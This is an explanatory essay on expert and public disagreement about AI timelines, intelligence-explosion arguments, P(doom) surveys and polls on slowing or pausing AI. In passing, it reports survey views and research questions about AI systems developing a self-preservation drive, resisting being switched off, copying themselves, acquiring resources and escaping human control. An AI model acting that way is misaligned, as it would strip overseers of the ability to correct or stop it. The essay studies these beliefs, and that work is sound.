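| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI handles almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Robots do the dishes as fast as people |
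| Rapid | AI researchers shrink years of work to months or even days | AI surpasses every freelance software engineer | Robots can assist in any home or factory |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as a person. Even by that standard, economists on average put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61 per cent.

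Yet the economic forecasts were mild. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of about 2 per cent in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run. Respondents also gave forecasts for the rapid scenario, in which AI finishes years of research in months. Economists still expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year, no faster than in the decades after the Second World War. They forecast that the richest tenth of households would own 80 per cent of all wealth by 2050, and that the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62 per cent to 55 per cent. Experts as a whole attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. The United States has seen similar levels of growth, participation and inequality before, though not all at once.

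Karger and colleagues found much more disagreement within each group than between groups, so you can't predict much about someone's forecast from the fact that they work for an AI company. In terms of the three senses of polarisation, opinions were spread out but only weakly sorted by profession.

They then asked where the disagreement comes from. Two economists may forecast different growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI does to an economy. Suppose, to simplify, that AI progress is either ordinary or rapid, and that everyone expects 2 per cent growth if it is ordinary.

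- Ana gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and Ben gives it 60 per cent, and both expect 4 per cent growth if it happens. Ana's overall forecast is 2.4 per cent and Ben's is 3.2 per cent. They disagree only about the pace of AI.
- Carla and Dev both give rapid progress a 40 per cent chance, but Carla expects it to bring 3 per cent growth and Dev expects 8 per cent. Carla's overall forecast is 2.4 per cent and Dev's is 4.4 per cent. They disagree only about the economy.

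A variance decomposition measures how much of the spread in forecasts comes from each source. Karger and colleagues found that experts who disagreed about the long run were mostly like Carla and Dev. This was surprising because other economists had argued that the pace of AI was the main source of disagreement.

The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the real argument is about how a capable model leads to a changed economy. But the result depends partly on how the survey team defined the scenarios. The rapid scenario sets no upper limit on AI's abilities, and it stops at 2030 while the economic forecasts run to 2050. One respondent might imagine AI levelling off just above human ability, and another might imagine an intelligence explosion in 2031. Both would choose "rapid", and the calculation would count their different growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics, although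 they disagree about AI.

Economists and the public also wanted different policies. Of the economists, 72 per cent supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37 per cent supported a universal basic income and only 14 per cent supported a government job guarantee. The public favoured both the targeted measures and the sweeping ones.

### Why 2027 and 2050 are not forecasts of the same event

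Headlines about expert timelines often put a date from the Forecasting Research Institute next to a much earlier one from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The Institute's 2026 publication, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported a median AGI date of 2050 among its expert panel and 2047 among superforecasters. Under its strict definition of AGI, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupation where AI takes longest to reach that level.

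Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave only an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it exists. If a forecaster gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, and even odds of arriving by 2050 if it does, she gives it only a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. She would therefore put the date by which AGI is as likely as not to arrive later than 2050.

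The AI Futures Project tracks milestones on the way to an intelligence explosion, including superintelligence and the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group had previously forecast, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then. Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence.

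Eleven months later the group changed its mind again. Its November 2026 update, listed among the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
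| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI fully automates coding | 2031 |
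| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI far exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2034 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |

The differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it is harder to achieve than AGI as the Institute defines it, yet even the Project's cautious model of December 2025 forecast superintelligence 13 years before the superforecasters' date for AGI. On this comparison, the two organisations are therefore further apart than their dates suggest.

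They also arrive at their dates differently. The Institute takes the median of a panel, so a few extreme answers hardly matter. The AI Futures Project is a small team that combines a mathematical model with its own judgement, and people who expected AI to take decades would have had little reason to join it. Its dates have moved back and forth by about four years within 20 months, which is a good reason not to plan around any one of them. Part of the reason they move so much, Mowshowitz explains in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is that when growth is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates can shift the forecast date a long way.

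Most recently, several forecasters brought their dates forward after a report by METR from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks they were right to, but that some went too far. He puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also wants people to have a plan in case 2027 passes uneventfully.

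The safety researcher Paul Christiano has long argued that takeoff would be relatively gradual. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he nonetheless warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". By November, according to Mowshowitz, he was calling for a pause. A gradual takeoff that began several years ago can reach its dangerous stage just as soon as a sudden one that hasn't started. It may therefore leave less time than expected by the many people who had found the idea reassuring.

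### What separates the worried from the unworried

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these differences. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.) He emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers.

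One survey of experts found two clusters of belief. People in the first regard AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn off a badly behaved AI, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the second regard advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Asked whether we can always just turn off AI systems that misbehave, safety researchers averaged 1.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 2.9. Still, 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

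The clusters also differed in what they knew. Safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on, because those means help with almost any goal. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard the term or knew it only by name, and the least worried people were generally the least familiar with such ideas. The most worried people knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

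Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start by explaining its concepts. This assumes that learning the concepts makes people worry, but people who already worry have more reason to learn them. Most of the safety researchers in his sample, roughly ten people, came from one Cambridge fellowship programme, so they may not be representative of safety researchers in general.

He also tried to change minds directly. Each respondent rated nine statements about AI risk, read one short text chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The texts were a summary of the dangers by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and, as a baseline, a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, and an expert with ten years of work in machine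 learning has little reason to revise her view after reading a few paragraphs. With about 28 people per text, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but a large one would probably have shown up.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, read each other's arguments and debated them for weeks. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the typical sceptic put it at about 0.1 per cent.

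The project found that the two sides understood each other's arguments and expected fairly similar things to happen before 2030, so neither confusion nor near-term expectations were the main source of disagreement. The most informative question they found was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but even a clear answer would have closed only a small part of the gap. The remaining gap reflected a difference in outlook. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes and how often people adapt, while the worried group gave more weight to how unusual it would be to share the planet with something smarter. When the Institute asked about the next thousand years instead of this century, both sides thought there was a substantial chance that AI would cause something terrible, which suggests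 that a good part of their dispute was about speed.

### The case made by Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Clark

In September 2026, 22 people published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the most prominent recent defence of the idea that a sudden leap is possible. They include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Yann LeCun, whom journalists usually name with Hinton and Bengio as the third "godfather" of AI, did not take part (HotNews.ro, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*). The list shows that senior people at rival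 companies take the possibility seriously, but not how many of their colleagues do, because co-authors choose one another.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while chips and factories take years. Frontier developers together employ only thousands of researchers today. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at a running cost similar to today's, a single developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These systems would then build better and cheaper successors.

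Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends largely on a number they call *r*, the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that more efficient software means a proportionally larger research workforce. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.5, the software becomes only about 1.4 times as efficient, and progress slows down. If *r* is exactly 1, the growth in the workforce offsets the growing difficulty, and progress continues at a steady rate. Estimating *r* therefore gives researchers a way to measure the diminishing returns that Walsh describes.

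Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They acknowledge that the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. The data also come from research done by people, and AI systems might run out of good ideas earlier or later than people would.

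Several other things could get in the way:

- **Computing power.** Researchers test ideas by running experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion. If small experiments reliably predict what works at large scale, it might. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.
- **Data.** AI can practise on mathematics and code because a computer checks the answers quickly. Biology gives slower, noisier and more expensive feedback.
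- **Tasks that resist automation.** A few jobs that only people can do could hold up everything else. Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation elsewhere could make up for this, but nobody knows which tasks will prove stubborn.
- **Waiting.** Training a leading model can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Improving an existing model avoids some of this delay.

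They conclude that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but are probably getting close. They think AI could automate all of AI research within a few years, and mention tentative extrapolations in which it completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. They are more cautious about the effects outside the laboratory. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they think that even AI that surpasses people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

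People who accept the same facts about AI in research interpret them differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. According to its report, some observers see AI's growing role in the labs as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of the software tools programmers have always used. METR (2025) faced the same problem when measuring how well AI does AI research. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect to follow from various hypothetical results.

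Better data could settle part of this disagreement. To estimate *r* properly, researchers need to know how AI companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, but the companies hold most of that information. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report it, along with how much of their research AI performs and how fast their models improve. They also want governments to develop ways of limiting how quickly capabilities grow, and to draw up emergency plans in advance, because an explosion could be over before a legislature finished debating it.

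## What does the public expect, and does it divide into camps?

Pollsters rarely ask the public about an intelligence explosion. They more often ask whether AI is moving too fast, is good or bad for society, or should be slowed down. The answers can mix up when people expect very capable AI, whether they think it will do good, and what they want done about it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, who expected AI to keep advancing and worried that people would overuse it, but said "the speed doesn't really bother me". Someone with the same forecast who dislikes it would tell a pollster that AI is moving "too fast", and the pollster could wrongly conclude that the two expect different things.

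### When people expect very capable AI

Americans once expected human-level machines to arrive about now. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a 2019 report on American opinion, gives 2,000 people's estimates of how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all of today's economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median estimate was 54 per cent by 2028 and 70 per cent by 2038. GovAI also fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, and the average reached 50 per cent in 2026. The same method gave 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016, but they were asked about machines that could do every task better than anyone.

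GovAI doubted that the stricter definition explained the 35-year gap, because its pilot study with another definition had also produced early dates. The gap may instead arise because people with no firm view answer "about fifty-fifty", which looks like an early forecast when the question is about the next ten years. The public's date now seems too early, because machines still can't do most physical jobs better than the median person. But AI researchers have since moved their date forward by more than a decade.

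Swedes were far more doubtful. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedish adults between June and October 2024, out of a random sample of 4,046 who were invited. Respondents said whether AI would ever bring about each of six large changes and, if so, when. The table gives the percentages for four of them.

| Change | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
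|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3 | 25.3 | 17.4 |
| A major increase in unemployment | 27.8 | 13.1 | 59.1 |
| AI does all types of jobs as well as people | 13.1 | 15.2 | 71.6 |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5 | 24.5 | 66.1 |

More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to do every job as well as a person, which is odd if the second is a step towards the first. The word "jobs" may explain this. AI researchers also give much later dates for occupations than for tasks, and a respondent may think that a machine could outwit every government but still not work as well as a human midwife. The yes-or-no format probably also made Swedes look more certain than they were. A person who thought there was a 30 per cent chance that AI would ever do every job would presumably answer no and be counted as a "never".

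Among respondents who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, older people tended to expect it sooner, and people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to expect it later. Both correlations were weak.

These surveys took place before the events of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38 per cent about as fast, and 8 per cent more slowly. People surprised by the pace may have moved their predicted dates earlier, but the answers to this question don't show what those dates are.

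### Whether people think AI will be good

In autumn 2026 more Americans thought AI was bad for society than good, but the size of the gap depended on the question. A four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults ended on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, 11 per cent thought its impact was positive, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. A month later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a poll by ABC, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent good.

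The favourable share had almost quadrupled in a month. Many Americans probably have no settled view and lean one way or the other when they are made to choose, which is a likelier explanation than nearly a third of the country warming to AI so quickly. People were also less gloomy about AI's effect on themselves than on society. Half told ABC's pollsters that AI was good for them personally, and 49 per cent said it was bad.

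The share of people who say they fear extinction also depends on the level of risk a poll asks about. In the ABC poll, 33 per cent of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 US adults for Politico on 13–15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. A headline could truthfully give the share of worried Americans as 17 per cent, 33 per cent or, counting all three Politico groups, 63 per cent. But if "high" in the ABC poll means roughly what "significant" means in the Politico poll, the results are close, with 33 per cent seeing at least that much risk in the first and 37 per cent in the second.

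Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that 55 to 65 per cent of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 22 to 33 per cent thought the risk very low or nonexistent. It rightly adds that these numbers measure people's fears and don't estimate the danger.

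Extinction was also the least common fear that ABC's pollsters asked about. Far more Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent), eliminating many jobs (65 per cent), or leaving people unable to make decisions without it (62 per cent). None of these requires a sudden takeoff, so a respondent who agrees with the critics who focus on present harms can be as worried as one who agrees with Yudkowsky.

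### Slow it, pause it or stop it?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. In a poll conducted on 24–28 September by the Associated Press and NORC, a social research organisation, 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing.

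Many Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before researchers and chief executives issued their warnings earlier that month. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63 per cent for 17–23 February, almost the same figure as the AP-NORC poll. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Pew recorded 16 per cent as unsure and AP-NORC hardly anyone. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Finding out whether the warnings strengthened that wish would take experiments that give different people different stories.

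People's general view of AI has worsened recently. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become more negative about AI after two years of becoming more positive, and that the shift was largest among young adults. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who saw a negative impact from AI rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, but sampling error alone could produce a change that small.

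Support for slowing AI doesn't necessarily mean support for stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 US adults CBS and YouGov interviewed on 16–18 September wanted to stop AI completely. Yet in Public First's poll, taken the same week, 48 per cent of Americans favoured a pause, 31 per cent wanted development to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. Respondents chose between pausing to reduce the risks, on the grounds that AI was already good enough, and continuing because of the significant benefits. This pause was less drastic than a complete stop, since it could end and people could keep the AI they already had. Across the six countries, support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain. It was the most popular answer in every country, but had at most a narrow majority.

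An AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely US voters on 10–11 June 2026 showed how much the alternative on offer matters. The poll, described in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), set three policies against each other in pairs: mandatory safety standards, no regulation, and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered | Result (%) |
|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78 to 8 |
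| Standards or a ban | 66 to 21 |
| A ban or no regulation | 63 to 17 |

Either 63 or 21 per cent of voters chose a ban, depending on the alternatives offered, so campaigners on opposing sides could each cite an accurate figure. Together, the three results show that most voters wanted standards and would have taken a ban over nothing. Support for a ban on local data centres also depended on the alternative. When the alternative was data centres with no special AI rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. Support for an identically worded ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails.

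The Institute wants more regulation, and its wording may have increased support for it. The poll described standards meant to prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control, while the no-regulation option left responsibility for illegal activity to users. Some items were also easy to agree with, such as the statement that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Eighty-six per cent agreed, but the statement didn't mention what a switch would cost or whether anybody knows how to build one. The ranking of the three policies is more trustworthy than the size of any majority, because only very heavily loaded questions could have reversed margins of 45 points or more.

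Mentioning China has a smaller effect than politicians seem to expect. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten chose developing AI carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Reuters/Ipsos found a similar split, with 73 per cent choosing to develop AI safely and 23 per cent choosing to stay ahead of the world. But most people in the CBS poll also said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Americans can want both caution and a lead, and the polls differ partly because their questions ask about different parts of that wish.

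Public First came closer to asking what people would give up. To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek report on the poll, notes that in several countries more people than not would accept falling behind others if it meant moving more responsibly and safely. But almost half of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 thought the United States should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks.

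People agree less about who should oversee AI. In the December Fox poll, 28 per cent of voters said the tech industry would do it best, 26 per cent said state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. According to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. The government therefore can't count on public trust even if it acts on the wish for slower AI.

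### How much does party explain?

Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. This 22-point gap could indicate polarisation. To measure how much of the disagreement it accounts for, we can score "too fast" as 1 and every other answer as 0, and assume the two parties are the same size.

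1. The average score is (0.76 + 0.54) ÷ 2 = 0.65.
2. The variance of a yes-or-no score, a measure of how much people differ, is the share of ones times the share of zeros. That gives 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.
3. Each party's average is 0.11 away from the overall average, so the variance between the parties is 0.11² = 0.0121.
4. Party therefore accounts for 0.0121 ÷ 0.2275, or about 5 per cent of the variance.

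The other 95 per cent is disagreement among Democrats and among Republicans. Most people in both parties say "too fast", so knowing a stranger's party wouldn't change your best guess of her answer.

The calculation leaves out independents, treats "about right" and "too slow" as the same answer, and ignores sampling error. Correcting for these would change the 5 per cent somewhat but wouldn't make party the main source of disagreement. A better objection is that variance makes gaps look small. If 90 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans had said "too fast", party would still account for only 27 per cent of the variance. Candidates in the two parties' primaries have good reason to give different speeches, because Democratic voters say "too fast" by three to one while Republican voters are almost evenly split.

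The same calculation works for other questions. Public First's figures are by vote in 2024, not by party.

| Answer and poll | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Variance accounted for by party (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of more economic inequality (ABC, October) | 66 | 36 | 9.0 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76 | 54 | 5.3 |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC, October) | 40 | 24 | 2.9 |
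| AI is bad for society (ABC, October) | 63 | 47 | 2.6 |
| Pause AI development (Public First, September) | 58 | 44 | 2.0 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June) | 71 | 66 | 0.3 |

Democrats and Republicans differ most where AI touches on an old political dispute, such as inequality. AP-NORC found a similar pattern in what people want from the government. Most people in both parties thought it highly important to keep AI under human control and to protect workers, but Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with countries like China, and Democrats to stress limiting environmental harm. People in both parties may therefore want slower AI but disagree about what they would give up for it.

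The public may be dividing more along party lines. YouGov (2026) found a gap of 5 points between the parties over the pace of AI in a poll from 29 May to 1 June. In September, prominent figures in the industry called for slower development, which Trump opposed, and later that month AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points. Partisans may have begun to follow their leaders. But the two pollsters use different samples and questions, and CBS reported in mid-September that opinions did not closely follow age or party. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that the parties had converged in their worry about AI but still differed over regulation. To show a real change, the same pollster would need to have asked the same question before and after September.

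Americans don't yet clearly favour either party on AI. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 22 per cent of Democrats and 22 per cent of Republicans said she would have done about the same, far more agreement than on other issues. People who don't see AI as their party's cause have less reason to dislike the other side over it, but these polls are only indirect evidence about hostility.

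Age doesn't divide the public reliably either, because the gap changes direction between polls. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 41 per cent of voters under 35 were concerned about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. But in the autumn, 70 per cent of people under 30 told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with 60 per cent of those aged 60 and over. Young people may have soured on AI over the summer, as Gallup's trend would suggest, but Fox News had already found both patterns within a few months. Its *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that voters under 30 were more likely than older ones to favour a careful approach in December 2025, but less likely in early 2026 to say that AI use was moving too fast.

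If the public does have camps, they may have little to do with party. The Swedish survey offers one way to look for them.

 Fors Connolly and colleagues used latent class analysis, a method that groups people by their pattern of answers:

- Optimists, 47 per cent of respondents, mostly expected medical breakthroughs and better living standards, and few expected mass unemployment or uncontrollable superintelligence.
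- Ambivalent people, 42 per cent, mostly expected medical breakthroughs as well, but about two thirds also expected uncontrollable superintelligence.
- Sceptics, 11 per cent, expected little from AI, good or bad.

The typical worried Swede was therefore also hopeful, expecting AI to cure diseases as well as to escape control, much as Amodei does in his two essays. People with higher education were more likely to be optimists. Three groups fit best by one standard measure and four by another, so the number of groups is partly a judgement.

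### What kind of rules people prefer

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested preferences for regulation in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Everyone compared nine pairs of proposals, covering AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

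People chose proposals that aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as large. Safety was most popular in Britain, Germany and the United States. Chinese respondents also chose safety more often, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Support for international rules was weakest in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement matters most. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

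Left-right ideology made little difference to any of these choices, but beliefs about AI's predictability did. Before the experiment, respondents rated how predictable they thought AI's consequences for society were, from 1 to 7. Those who found them unpredictable preferred safety more strongly than those who found them predictable. This rating is the survey's closest link to the idea of a singularity, though a person can find AI's effects on jobs or elections unpredictable without expecting machines to improve themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg also measured this belief rather than assigning it at random, so feeling that AI is unpredictable may make people want safety, or a general unease about AI may produce both answers.

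Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety than people with none of these. Since people like them write most laws and run most companies, policy could favour innovation more than the public does, even without lobbying. The experiment is limited because "people's safety against AI harms" is easy to support when it requires giving nothing up. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to be fair by describing benefits and risks at similar length before each set of choices.

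### How much people care

Many people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction still consider other issues more pressing. The Argument, a US magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten ranked at least two other issues above AI.

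It may be unfair to say they "don't care." A voter might think extinction is likely but distant, doubt that any candidate could prevent it, or have answered "likely" without much thought. These answers also came before the summer's AI hacking incidents and September's warnings. Exit polls are better evidence of what moved voters in November. Jain, the magazine's director of political data, expected opinion to shift quickly once people felt AI's effects in their own lives. He compared it to abortion, where little in the polls indicated how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

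## Does hearing these stories change what people believe or want?

People who read a lot about AI and extinction may worry because of what they read, or they may read it because they already worry. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with an ordinary poll, but they can with a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign people to read different texts. If the groups are large, they will be much alike in age, politics and temperament, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be explained by chance must come from the text.

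### Do stories about extinction distract people from present harms?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already doing damage. It complained that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how societies assess risk). *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such stories crowd out other worries. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

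One group of participants read five news headlines and opening lines that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about harms AI already causes, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

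The extinction headlines made extinction seem more possible. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by about that much if one reader in four moved up a point and the rest didn't change. If the headlines also distracted people from AI's present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

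| Rating of present harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change when repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would matter if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six changes is negative, a drop of 0.42, and it narrowly failed the stricter test that Hoes and Gilardi applied. They used that test because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with the usual one-in-twenty threshold they could expect three or four to look true by chance. The drop is still worth taking seriously, since an unfair hiring program may well seem a smaller matter to somebody who has just read about the end of humanity. But the June experiment was larger, and its margin of error on this question works out at roughly 0.3 either way, which is hard to reconcile with a true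 drop of 0.42. The only change that passed the stricter test was a rise of 0.18, the opposite of what distraction would produce.

Whatever they had read, participants thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The control group read nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading anything about AI. Hoes and Gilardi still give good reason to think that extinction stories don't make the public complacent about bias or misinformation. Their design can't show whether the stories take up editors' and lawmakers' time.

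### Does a nearer date cause more alarm?

People who tell stories about a sudden takeoff usually give an early date, and they tend to assume that a near danger will rouse an audience more than a distant one. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested this assumption on 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups each read that experts expected "transformative AI" by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and that it could replace people in work ranging from software engineering to teaching and nursing. A fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how much they worried about losing work, and rated several policies.

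The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports mostly null results. Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more concerned about job loss, or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast and compared them with the control group, the forecast readers were more concerned about technological unemployment but wanted the same policies.

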